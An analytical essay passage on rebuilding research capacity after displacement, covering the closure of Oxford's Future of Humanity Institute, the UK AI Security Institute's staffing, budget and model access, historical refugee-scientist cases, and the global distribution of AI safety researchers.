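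The delays also prevented some of FHI's research. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes a forecasting project that Jan Kulveit led during the first wave of COVID-19. A donor offered to pay for expanding the forecasts to cover the whole world, but the expansion never happened. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the money would have paid outside software engineers.

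The university had its own complaints about FHI, whose staff used Gmail instead of the official email system and travelled without risk assessments. They once forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a guest, and the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. These were small offences, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI manager, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

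Oxford's philosophers and FHI also disagreed about what counted as good work. The philosophers valued articles in prestigious journals, while FHI wanted ideas that might improve the world, whatever form they took. FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its staff weren't philosophers. An academic in another department told Ough that the philosophers didn't seem to think much of FHI.

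In his resignation letter, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt hadn't sent it there. Bostrom thought this set FHI back by about a year. Open Philanthropy's appeal to the head of the university for more autonomy for FHI was also badly received.

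In a 1996 email to a mailing list, Bostrom wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He published the email with an apology in January 2023, when he learned that a critic, Émile Torres, was about to release it. Torres and others saw the email as evidence that eugenics lay behind the concern for the distant future that Bostrom's work had encouraged. Some FHI staff found the apology inadequate. The university concluded in August 2023 that Bostrom did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere.

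The email can't have caused the freeze, which began more than two years before the email became public. It could have made the faculty less willing to rescue the institute, but Bostrom says the university denied any connection with the closure. He was told that Oxford lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. Publicly, the university said only that it had reviewed its research structures and decided to close the institute, and the faculty's chair declined an interview with Ough. The most detailed accounts therefore come from FHI's side.

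Sandberg admits that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics" and several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages. It also kept the informal habits of a tiny group after it had grown to 40 people.

An institute could survive under the faculty's rules. The Global Priorities Institute, which also studied large questions about the future, was still working within the same faculty when Ough wrote in November 2024. Its research looked more like ordinary academic philosophy, so it may have needed fewer exceptions to those rules. FHI's management probably made a difficult arrangement much worse, but a more tactful director would still have had to fit engineers, biologists and computer scientists into a philosophy department.

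FHI's senior staff discussed having a chief executive take over management from Bostrom, moving the institute into the physics faculty or an Oxford college, or leaving the university, as GovAI had. They were reluctant to give up the Oxford name, and none of the plans worked. Bostrom later wished he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020.

### What survived the closure

Many of FHI's best-known former researchers had left before it closed. Sandberg estimates that only about 30 percent of the people FHI hired received an offer to stay after their first contract, which usually lasted two or three years. Jan Leike, for example, worked on AI safety there in the 2010s, then led alignment research at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic. His career is evidence that FHI attracted good people and perhaps taught them something, but it doesn't show how well the field coped with losing the institute.

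GovAI is a better test because a whole team left the university while it still had a leader, the political scientist Allan Dafoe, and a research programme, which he had published in 2018. After the move, it could hire without asking the faculty. Sandberg calls it one of the leading institutions in its field. He is hardly a neutral judge, but GovAI did keep publishing and growing while FHI shrank.

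Those who had stayed longer dispersed. Toby Ord, a philosopher known for his book on threats to humanity's survival, now works on AI governance at another Oxford centre, the Oxford Martin School. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company trying to build safe AI. Eric Drexler continued to work on AI strategy, and Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. Most could continue their own research, as established professors usually could after the German dismissals.

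Other institutions were already studying some of FHI's subjects when it closed. Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped start the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012, and several newer organisations work on similar questions. AI companies, which had once paid little attention to alignment, had their own alignment teams by then.

FHI's training was harder to replace. The Research Scholars Programme, which began in 2018, gave young researchers two years to explore several fields before choosing one. FHI also funded doctoral students in subjects as different as law and zoology. The freeze stopped new scholars from joining, and Sandberg thinks the loss of this junior group was especially damaging. A scholar could go on to a good job at GovAI or an AI company, but those employers mostly wanted people for particular projects.

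The ideas and most of the careers therefore survived, but the mixture of disciplines in one building did not. At a pub gathering after the closure, Ord told his former colleagues that perhaps nothing would replace that kind of organisation, and that perhaps this was all right because the work that had grown out of FHI was doing well. AI governance is doing well, but young researchers who wanted to spend two years moving between philosophy, biology and computer science had lost one of the few places that would pay them to do it.

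### Building an institute inside the government

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Downing Street. They told him that AI was advancing at a pace that surprised even them. In November Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute at an international summit at Bletchley Park.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that governments needed to understand AI better to make good policy on it. The institute would study the most advanced systems and develop tools for regulating them, but would not be a regulator itself. In February 2025 the institute, whose work had included security from the start, became the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), the minister responsible, told Parliament that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

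The institute is in most respects a mission laboratory like Los Alamos, but its staff can leave for much better-paid jobs whenever they like.

The AI Security Institute's pay is generous by British government standards. Most offers for technical jobs fall between £65,000 and £145,000, including a base salary and a technical allowance that lets the institute pay more for scarce skills. The institute also contributes 28.97 percent of base salary to a pension. Someone with a base of £70,000 and an allowance of £50,000 would earn £120,000 and get about £20,000 a year towards a pension.

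AI companies can offer many times that. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), many staff turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars, and recruitment remains difficult. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old Harvard graduate, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco and leads a team that tries to break AI systems' safeguards. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs the institute, sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest, before the company's value rose enormously.

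Well-known leaders probably helped persuade people like Davies. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team and, before that, had been an early member of FHI's.

Researchers also get access to systems that outsiders can't study. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) lists a research partnership with Google DeepMind and closer work with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under agreements with the government. By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced AI models. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States that could test Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. The institute published its findings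 six days after Anthropic announced the model.

The AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand this access, so a company could presumably refuse to hand over its next model. Sources disagree about how much companies reveal. The institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches", while The Star reports that the institute's researchers don't learn how the leading models are trained. Perhaps companies discuss their safeguards but withhold the details of training.

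### Checking the numbers

The institute reports more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. The Star reports roughly 100 employees in all, probably a rounded count of the technical staff. The minister for AI also mentioned over a hundred technical experts in an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). The technical staff alone is therefore more than twice the size of FHI at its peak.

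Published budget figures appear to differ more. The institute gives its funding as £66 million a year, while The Star reports £360 million of government money. If both are right, the £360 million must be a total for several years, since it would last about five and a half years at the institute's annual rate.

The British institute's annual budget of £66 million, or about $88 million, was roughly nine times the $10 million or so that the American government's equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive in 2026. Using the £360 million figure, or about $480 million, would raise the ratio to 48, but that figure is not an annual budget.

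Salaries account for only part of the institute's spending. Even if 100 technical staff each earned £145,000, they would cost £14.5 million, less than a quarter of a year's budget. The institute also funds outside research, with more than £15 million in grants, and has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Modern alignment research often needs that kind of computing, although FHI's philosophers never did.

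In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute. That would pay for almost two more years at £66 million a year, though the government may spend it on expansion instead.

### New capacity or the same people

Hiring a hundred people to work on AI risks in London may have added fewer than a hundred such researchers worldwide. Irving, Leung and Summerfield already had senior posts. Some of the other staff came from AI companies and nonprofits, where they may also have worked on safety. Nobody has published a count of their previous jobs.

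When the London institute hires an experienced safety researcher, the field grows only if the resulting chain of replacements brings in someone new. Suppose a researcher leaves OpenAI for the institute, and OpenAI replaces that person with someone from a university. If the university then hires a physicist who has never worked on AI safety, the field has gained one researcher. If the university can't find anyone and leaves the post empty, the institute has one more researcher and the university has one fewer, so the field hasn't grown.

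The British government created vacancies, but experienced people were scarce, and money can't produce them as quickly as it can create jobs. American mathematics departments had the opposite problem in the 1990s, with many excellent candidates and few vacancies.

Some of the institute's staff were probably new to the field, since it recruited from British intelligence agencies as well as AI companies. Hiring people early in their careers, such as Davies, may also keep them from going into commercial AI work. The grants to outside researchers could draw more people into the field, though much of that money may go to people who already study AI safety.

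Moving experienced researchers can be useful even when it doesn't increase their number. Leung could advise one company while she was at OpenAI, but in London she helped build a team that tests several companies' systems and reports to ministers. The institute also gives away its testing software, Inspect, which other governments and universities use. Britain gained a new ability to examine advanced AI, though the senior staff had mostly come from elsewhere.

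Being inside the government also carries risks. In July 2026, ministers said the institute would move from the science department to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. That may give it more influence, but could also tie it more closely to one prime minister. Parliament's Business and Trade Committee complained in 2026 that the institute had taken almost two months to respond properly to a request for a meeting. FHI's history is a reason to take such complaints seriously.

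The institute's leadership has already changed. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would leave her full-time post at the end of September for personal reasons and stay on as an adviser. By November the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). It is too early to tell whether recruits who came partly to work with the first leaders will stay under new ones.

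### The four dates for MIRI, FHI and the AI Security Institute

MIRI has no dates to record because it kept its positions and its office in Berkeley. The dates for FHI cover what its researchers did after the freeze, not the founding of the original institute.

| | Former FHI researchers | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Break or arrival | Freeze from 2020; closure on 16 April 2024 | Announced in November 2023 |
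| First paid posts and workplace | 2021 for GovAI; by November 2024 for several of the last to leave | By about the end of 2023 |
| First regular seminar or notable result | GovAI continued its existing research from 2021 | Testing of AI models from about the end of 2023; first paper in *Science* in 2025 |
| First locally trained researcher in a post | Not known | Not known |

The paper in *Science* was a study, with more than 76,000 participants, of how AI systems persuade people. The earlier testing better indicates how quickly the institute started, although its first staff already had years of experience from other places. The institute awards no degrees, so its fourth date will have to be based on people who learned the work there and then took it elsewhere.

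## Which designs restored research capacity fastest

The AI Security Institute was testing models within about two months of its announcement, and Istanbul University had 42 German academics working there five months after it opened. Governments can start a research institution quickly, but a fast start doesn't reliably predict who will be doing the research twenty years later.

The comparison below covers ten cases from the twentieth century. It leaves out the AI safety institutes and the moves since 2022 because they are too recent to judge by what was left after twenty years. The Istanbul dates are for the mathematicians. "By" before a date means the actual date may be earlier, since a less well-known person may have found a post sooner.

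| Case and design | Start | Posts and workplace | First seminar or result | First local successor in a post | Main funder | Twenty years on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refugees in Britain and America: individual placement | April 1933 | From 1933; half abroad by end of 1936 | 1934 | About 1940, judging by patents | Rockefeller Foundation, aid committees | Patenting gains in the refugees' fields near their peak |
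| Istanbul: group transplant | Autumn 1933 | Autumn 1933 | 1935 | By 1945 | Turkish state | Applied mathematics mainly at another Istanbul university |
| New York: placement, then a new institute | 1934 | 1934, on grants | 1937 | By 1951 | Outside grants, then military contracts | A growing institute, with Courant still in charge |
| Strasbourg at Clermont: evacuated university | September 1939 | Autumn 1939 | December 1940 | By 1945 | French state | University back in Strasbourg; Bourbaki still publishing |
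| Los Alamos: mission laboratory | March 1943 | Spring 1943 | April 1943; test explosion in July 1945 | None; no degrees | US Army | A permanent weapons laboratory |
| Nancy: rebuilding at home | 1945 | 1945 | June 1947 | By 1954 | French state, Rockefeller Foundation | Schwartz, Dieudonné and Godement long gone |
| Bonn: rebuilding at home | Dismissals 1933; Hirzebruch 1956 | 1956 | July 1957 | By about 1969 | State university, then research council | A guest programme, but no institute yet |
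| IHES: visitor institute | June 1958 | By 1959 | 1960 | By 1970 | Companies, then also the French state | Still running without Grothendieck |
| Soviet mathematicians in America: ordinary hiring | December 1991 | Early 1990s | None of their own | Not known | American universities | Productive émigrés, but no clear rise in total output by 2008 |
| Scientists who stayed in the former Soviet Union: emergency grants | December 1991 | Kept workplaces; grants from 1993 | Extra papers, 1994–97 | Not known | George Soros | Not known; data end in 2002 |

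### Time to first results

Eight communities have a first seminar or result of their own that can be dated, and they reached it between one month and three years after arriving. The differences between them are smaller than the uncertainty about which start and end points to use. Los Alamos took one month if its planning conferences count, and 28 months if only the test explosion does. Bonn took one year from Hirzebruch's appointment but 24 years from the dismissals, so it is either among the fastest or by far the slowest, depending on the starting point.

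The times may be so similar because experienced researchers keep much of their capacity when they move. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (Yan and Ni, 2026) tested this on 11,535 professors who moved between American research universities from 2011 to 2020. The study extended the linear trend in each professor's output before the move and compared it with what the professor published afterward.

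On average, output after the move was within about 3 percent of the prediction, and the largest gap in any year was about 5 percent. Professors who moved to more prestigious universities showed no lasting gain either. The citation impact of movers' papers gradually fell to about 11 percent below the prediction after four years. The clearest change was a rise of about two percentage points in the share of new co-authors.

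Projecting a straight line from earlier output can hide a real benefit of moving. Suppose a chemist published four, five and six papers in the three years before a move. The line predicts seven, eight and nine for the next three. If the chemist publishes exactly that many, the estimated effect is zero, even if the old university could never have supported more than six a year. Yan and Ni therefore also matched 6,837 movers with professors who had stayed, had the same rank and department, and had published about as much. Again they found practically no difference.

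By contrast, *Academic collaborations and movements towards successful careers in physics* (She, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) followed 35,708 physicists and found that those who moved between countries more often generally published more, received more citations per paper and were more likely to lead research groups. But successful people also get more invitations to move, and the sample excludes anyone whose career lasted less than 15 years. A physicist who added a foreign affiliation without leaving home would also count as having moved. Yan and Ni's design handles these problems better, although it covers only one country.

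Neither study is about refugees. An American professor who changes universities usually has a contract, a common language and time to prepare. Still, if a voluntary move changes output so little, early success after a forced move probably owes more to the people who moved than to the host. The date of the first result is therefore the weakest of the three measures for comparing designs.

### Time to a locally trained generation

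Most of the dates for first local successors are upper limits, which makes them hard to rank. The first recorded successor appeared after 17 years in New York and 12 in Istanbul, but both places may have had earlier successors missing from the histories, so Istanbul wasn't necessarily faster.

The time to the first doctorate is a fairer comparison where the dates are known. Istanbul awarded its first two doctorates in mathematics in 1939, six years after the professors arrived. According to Ziegler, a former president of the German mathematicians' association, the first of Hirzebruch's 52 doctoral students finished in 1961, about five years after Hirzebruch came to Bonn. A doctorate takes several years, so neither place could have gone much faster. The designs differ more in whether they trained doctoral students at all. Los Alamos and the IHES awarded no degrees and relied on universities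 for young researchers, while individual placement put refugees in departments that already had doctoral students.

A host can train its own next generation quickly and still do little to rebuild the community it took in. In Istanbul, Erichsen explains, only the Turkish assistants could take the habilitation, the qualification for a professorship, and the university intended them to inherit the émigrés' chairs. This was a sensible way to build Turkish science, and it worked for several departments, but it left the younger half of the displaced community, forty to fifty German scientists, with practically no chance of promotion.

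### Survival after the founder or the emergency

New York was slow on the first measure and had the longest time from arrival on the second, but it did very well on the third. Courant's institute had a new director as soon as he retired, and the IHES and Bonn also outlasted the people who had made them famous. Los Alamos survived, but it was smaller and most of its leading scientists had left. Istanbul's doctoral programme continued after the refugees left, although the subject they had brought moved to another university.

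Having a capable successor already there helped in each of these places. Stoker had worked with Courant for two decades, Deligne had come through Grothendieck's seminar, and Erim was in Istanbul before any of the refugees arrived. Nancy had also hired its own student, Lions, by 1954, but its great period still ended because its best-known professors had better offers. A successor can keep a school going when one person leaves, but probably not when most of the leaders go within three years.

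Individual placement is hard to score here because it created no institution that could close, and the refugees' influence on American chemistry peaked when many of them had already reached retirement age. Placement did well at keeping a field alive somewhere, but usually failed from the start at preserving a particular group and its way of working.

### Leading people and local students

Bonn is the best evidence for hiring a few leading people early. Hirzebruch stayed for the rest of his career and attracted other leading mathematicians. Zagier includes Egbert Brieskorn among them, who had earned his doctorate under Hirzebruch and returned as a professor in 1975. German departments that lost such people after 1933 made weaker appointments for decades. Later research that Iaria and colleagues review also finds that star scientists attract other good ones, though they don't seem to make their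 colleagues more productive.

Istanbul is the main evidence against relying on star researchers. Von Mises left after six years despite his high salary, and his departure ended hopes of a lasting international group there. Stars can also follow improvement rather than cause it, because ambitious people prefer places that are already improving. A star seems to help a great deal by staying for decades, which a host can encourage but can't buy in advance.

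Students made little difference to the first results. Los Alamos had none, and its work went faster than anyone else's. Students mattered for the second measure almost by definition, and New York's supply of bright, poor young people also gave Courant a reason to stay there. But Istanbul had able students too and still lost its three mathematicians. The IHES managed without enrolling any because it could draw on the universities of Paris, which a remote institute could not do. Local students therefore look necessary for lasting capacity, though they can be at a university an hour away.

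### Money and the freedom to hire

Long-term funding should help people take risks. Waldinger's 2012 draft cites a study which found that grants from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American research charity, made scientists more likely to publish high-impact papers. These grants tolerate early failure and reward long-term success. By contrast, ordinary grants from the US National Institutes of Health had only a limited effect on the scientists who narrowly won them.

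Yet the three institutions that lasted best mostly lacked such promises. Courant began on temporary grants, the IHES was short of money until the early 1970s, and Bonn's yearly meeting started with 1,000 marks. By contrast, Istanbul had five-year contracts and a state budget from the start. Hirzebruch and the IHES professors did have permanent posts, so they could wait out periods when other funding was short. Bonn also avoided a gap between funders. A secure post for the leader and an unbroken budget may matter more than one long grant, though these examples all come from mathematics, where a group can survive a year with little funding.

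Quick hiring helped people who were in danger. According to the We Refugees Archive, the economist Fritz Neumark received his appointment in Istanbul three weeks after his dismissal letter from Frankfurt. By contrast, the Future of Humanity Institute had millions of pounds but could hardly hire anyone, and it shrank until it closed.

Istanbul was quick because ministers could decide everything, but ministers later refused to renew Geiringer's contract. An institution that makes its own decisions may be slower to start but safer to work for. Waldinger's draft also cites research by Aghion and colleagues, who found that universities with more autonomy and more competition got more research out of extra funding. Courant and Hirzebruch, who built their groups slowly, fit this pattern. Courant's two main recruits came in 1937, three years after he did, and Tits came to Bonn eight years after Hirzebruch.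 Neither delay did obvious harm, presumably because Courant and Hirzebruch were choosing colleagues for the next thirty years.

### Moving as a group

Groups that moved together resumed research quickly. Whole university teams went to Los Alamos with their accelerators, and the governance researchers who left Oxford as a team continued their existing work. German physicists and chemists published less after losing a co-author, so keeping collaborators together should be valuable.

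The case against moving scientists as a group is that those who travelled alone also resumed work quickly, and that a group that arrives together can also leave together. When the Turkish government refused to keep Geiringer, it lost von Mises as well. Staying together in Clermont made it easier for the Germans to arrest the Strasbourg students. Moving as a group probably matters most for people who share instruments or are midway through a joint project. A group of mathematicians can manage with letters and a few meetings a year, as Bourbaki did.

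### Contact with the leading centres

The strongest evidence on any of these causes comes from the First World War, which split the scientific world into the Allies and the Central Powers. After the war, the Allies barred scientists from Germany and its partners from most international meetings until about 1926. Iaria and colleagues used the date stamps that Harvard's librarians put on each new journal to measure how much the war and the boycott slowed the exchange of ideas. Before the war, a German journal of analytical chemistry reached Harvard about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100.

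Citations to the other camp's recent work fell by about 85 percent relative to citations to home-country research. Scientists seem not to have known about the enemy's new papers. Spite is a less likely explanation, because they kept citing the enemy's pre-war papers as before.

To find out what this did to research, the economists followed 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914, and counted their papers in leading journals from 1905 to 1930. In simplified form, they estimated:

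Papers(i, t) = Scientist(i) + Year(t) + β × After1914(t) × Reliance(i) + Controls(i, t) + error(i, t)

Here i is a scientist and t is a year, and the first two terms allow for lasting differences between scientists and for differences between years. Reliance(i) is the share of pre-war citations in that scientist's field and country that went to top 1 percent research from the opposing camp. The estimate of β was about −1.7, so scientists in a field that had directed ten percentage points more of its citations to the opposing camp's best work, and ten fewer to the best work at home, would have published about 0.17 standard deviations fewer papers a year after 1914.

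American biochemists had depended heavily on German research. About 32 percent of their citations to leading research went to work from the Central Powers, compared with 6 percent for American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about a third relative to the biologists'. Italian physicists, among the most dependent, lost an estimated 55 percent of their output relative to a field that had cited only leading work from home. Scientists who had relied on the other camp had not caught up by 1930, several years after the boycott ended. In absolute terms, the more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the less productive half.

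The war could have hurt these scientists in other ways, so Iaria and colleagues controlled for deaths and fighting in each country. They also checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign work had not died more often. Leaving out chemists, many of whom had worked on poison gas, made little difference to the results.

This is good evidence that severe isolation does lasting damage and hurts the best researchers most, but much weaker evidence that more contact explains why one refuge did better than another. Few of the communities in the table were cut off as badly as the American biochemists, and even in Istanbul the mathematicians kept publishing.

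Journals now arrive online the day they appear, so distance no longer has the effect it had in 1917. Iaria and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty today is picking out the important work from millions of papers, and personal contact can still help with that. In Bonn, participants learned of Bott's theorem from Bott himself, a year after he proved it. Contact can help even when nobody can travel. Atiyah and Zagier report that Hirzebruch invited Soviet mathematicians every year, although the authorities let some of them come only in 1967. Unanswered invitations often still helped the recipients by showing officials that these mathematicians had a reputation in the West.

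### How far to trust the ranking

We can be fairly confident that the designs differed little in how soon they produced results and much more in what remained later. How they rank on each measure is far less certain. Six possible causes, each either present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, so no calculation could separate them with only ten cases.

The ten cases are also not independent of one another. Courant wrote a plan for Istanbul, built the institute in New York and helped block Hirzebruch's first plan for a Max Planck institute. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for refugees in Britain and America, for Courant's first post and for foreign guests in Nancy. If Courant and the foundation had unusually good judgment, several designs will look better than they would if other people and funders had used them.

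Most failures are also missing from the historical record. Hirzebruch's plans of 1958 and 1960 failed, and we know about them mainly because he succeeded later. Someone with the same plans who gave up in 1960 would probably not appear in any history. Small institutes that began on temporary grants and grew slowly therefore look safer than they are, because the record includes the one in New York but few of the similar ones that failed.

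The effect of design is also hard to separate from the effect of money. The three places that lasted best were in the United States, France and West Germany, which all spent far more on science after the war. Turkey was the only poor country in the table to take in refugees, and no rich country in the table tried its design, the group transplant. A group transplant to a rich country might have lasted much longer, and Courant's institute might never have grown beyond one room if he had built it in Istanbul.

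Finally, seven of the ten cases are mainly about mathematicians, who need little equipment. Baruffaldi and Gaessler found that laboratory heads who lost less than $100,000 worth of equipment and materials were virtually unaffected, while those who lost more were hurt for decades. A mathematician who left everything behind would usually be in the first group. The physicist Arthur von Hippel, who lost his apparatus to Turkish customs, left within a year. If the table were mostly about experimental scientists, moving whole groups with their instruments might well look like the most important cause.

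## Spreading AI safety researchers over more countries

A mathematician can start again with a salary, a library and a few good colleagues. Many AI safety researchers also need a lot of computing power and permission to study private companies' models, and they can't take either with them when they move. Anyone who wants to spread the field over more countries has to plan for this, with only poor data on how many people work in the field and where.

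### The size of the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the AI safety field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, counting two half-time workers as one. About 600 do technical research, and 500 work on governance, policy and advocacy. The author listed every safety organisation that turned up in searches, looked at its staff page and publications, and guessed how many people worked there full time. The same author's 2022 estimate was 400.

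Critics think the total is too low. It includes only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it misses many university researchers and much of the work in China. One academic estimated that the Center for Human-Compatible AI, at the University of California, Berkeley, had 18 technical researchers, while the count listed 10. The count also listed 50 technical staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, which now reports more than 100.

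Another reader noticed that the figures for earlier years had risen since the 2022 version, and suggested that the new technical figure might be too low by 50 to 100 percent. The author replied that the older figures rose partly because he had used a simpler method, which assumes that every organisation has always had its current number of staff. That explains some of the revision, but the new figure still doesn't include the missing academics.

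Conference papers also suggest that many people work on safety outside the known organisations. A separate project used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by the three main machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), based on their titles and abstracts. It classed 9 papers as AI safety in 2019, 101 in 2023 and 999 in 2026, before that year's NeurIPS had taken place. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3 to 8.3 percent. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder.

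Many of the other authors may write one safety paper a year alongside other work. They add to the field's output, but they wouldn't need a new position if a safety institute closed. A count of people whose jobs depend on AI safety is therefore more useful for planning a relocation, even if it leaves out people who do much of the research.

### Output by country

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University counts safety articles by their authors' countries. Its definition of safety is broad and includes subjects such as algorithmic fairness. An article with authors in two countries counts for both.

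| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Share of all safety articles | Share of the most cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 2% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 4% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 4% |

These shares are less reliable than they look. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* attributed 40 percent of the articles from 2017 to 2022 to the United States. The two periods overlap by four years, so the drop from 40 to 21 percent probably reflects changes in the data more than changes in where people worked.

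Many articles have no usable location. For AI research as a whole, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) could not assign a country to 39 percent of the papers from 2024. It used OpenAlex, the database Ding used to follow Ukrainian scholars, and Gross found that OpenAlex fails to label many foreign institutions and leans towards Western ones. ETO also leaves out articles without an English title or abstract and unpublished research, which must include a good deal of the safety work inside companies.

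*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* names San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington as the places where most of the field's talent works, but gives no numbers. None of these sources gives the two figures a planner would want to know: how many safety researchers live in each city and how many of them hold temporary visas.

### Moves and visas

Better data exist on AI researchers in general. The *AI Index Report* tracks authors and inventors outside China, and calculates how many more enter each country than leave it. This net flow into the United States fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, both as 12-month averages.

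Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), a summary of the report, describes an 89 percent drop since 2017 in the number of AI scholars moving to the United States. If that figure comes from the same net-flow data, the wording is misleading, because net flow can also fall when more people leave. Suppose 400 people arrive and 75 leave in one year, for a net gain of 325. If 350 arrive and 324 leave the next year, the net gain falls to 26, although arrivals fall by only an eighth.

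Most leading AI researchers in the United States seem to have stayed so far. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed 100 leading researchers who had earned their first degree in China and were working in the United States in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. The ten included Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, one of China's best-known AI companies.

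The flow of newcomers looks weaker. In Sheehan and Zhuang's data, 37 percent of the top researchers with a first degree from China worked there in 2019. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, citing The Economist, reports that the share was nearly 70 percent in 2025. But BCG's *Top Talent Tracker, Q2 2026* found that the United States widened its lead in attracting highly skilled people of all kinds in 2025. BCG compares countries' shares, and a country's share can rise even in a year when fewer people move overall.

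New visa rules could reduce arrivals further. Many foreign graduates of American universities start their American careers through Optional Practical Training, a scheme that lets them work for one to three years. *Closing America's Front Door* (O'Brien 2026) describes a government proposal to charge universities $70,000 the first time they recommend a student for the scheme and $30,000 after that. A university would typically pay $100,000 for a science graduate who used all three years. O'Brien thinks fees of this size would essentially destroy the scheme.

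*The Trump administration proposes $103,000 fee for H1-B visas* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a similar plan for the main work visa for skilled foreigners. A large AI company could pay that without much trouble, but a single fee would be a serious expense for most of the technical safety organisations in the FTE count, which average nine staff each.

In *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers*, Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that nearly 70 percent of the AI researchers they surveyed in the United States considered visas a serious problem for research there. The figure was 44 percent in Britain and 29 percent in Canada. The United States was still the most popular destination by far. Of the respondents who lived elsewhere, 58 percent saw more than a one-in-four chance of moving there within three years, compared with 35 percent for Britain. Only 17 percent of the researchers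 contacted answered, and much has changed since 2021, but the result suggests that other countries benefit mainly when the United States turns people away.

If these trends hold for AI safety, the American hub is more likely to lose newcomers than current staff. That would resemble the slow decline in hiring at German departments after 1933 more than the dismissals. A second hub could help by employing people who can no longer start a career in California, without requiring anyone already there to leave.

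### How AI safety differs from the earlier cases

A refugee offered a professorship in Istanbul in 1933 might otherwise have had no job. Most AI safety researchers still have their posts, so one in San Francisco who is offered a job in London can choose to stay. Many also have working partners and children in school. A new hub will therefore tend to attract people who already wanted to move, and those who regret moving can usually go back.

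A new institute will also have to compete with company pay. Education Research Report's *Universities Are Struggling to Keep AI Talent* (2026) summarises a study that followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The top 1 percent of scientists who publish from industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap five times as large as in 2001. Researchers who moved to industry published less and patented more. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) reports a major shift of AI talent to the top technology firms between 2005 and 2020. Publishing at AI conferences predicted a move to one of those firms more strongly than a move to a university. An institute that trains good researchers should expect to lose many of them to industry.

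Von Mises accepted lower pay to move to Harvard, so pay doesn't decide everything, but he was moving towards the leading centre of his field. Researchers joining a new institute in a smaller city would have to both accept less money and move away from the centre.

AI systems also do part of the research. Both counts of the field used them, one to find organisations and the other to classify papers, and AI writes most of the code at the leading companies. A group of ten with good models and plenty of computing power can probably do work that needed a much larger team a few years ago. A displaced group should therefore be easier to house, because it needs fewer desks. But relying on AI makes losing access to models more harmful, since the group would lose some of its labour as well as what it studies.

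### Working inside the companies

Frontier model access depends on the consent of the companies that own the models, and outsiders have obtained it on varying terms.

OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models since the launch of GPT-4. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, had more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while it works through a problem. The companies also supplied private information about how they used and monitored AI, and they decided how much of it METR could publish.

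In October 2026 Anthropic went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now had access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These organisations publish independently on an agreed set of subjects, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

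Such agreements give access to people the companies don't employ, which a hub outside the companies would need. For now they cover very few people, and the companies chose them. An institute founded in another country would have to negotiate its own agreement, and might have little to offer in return.

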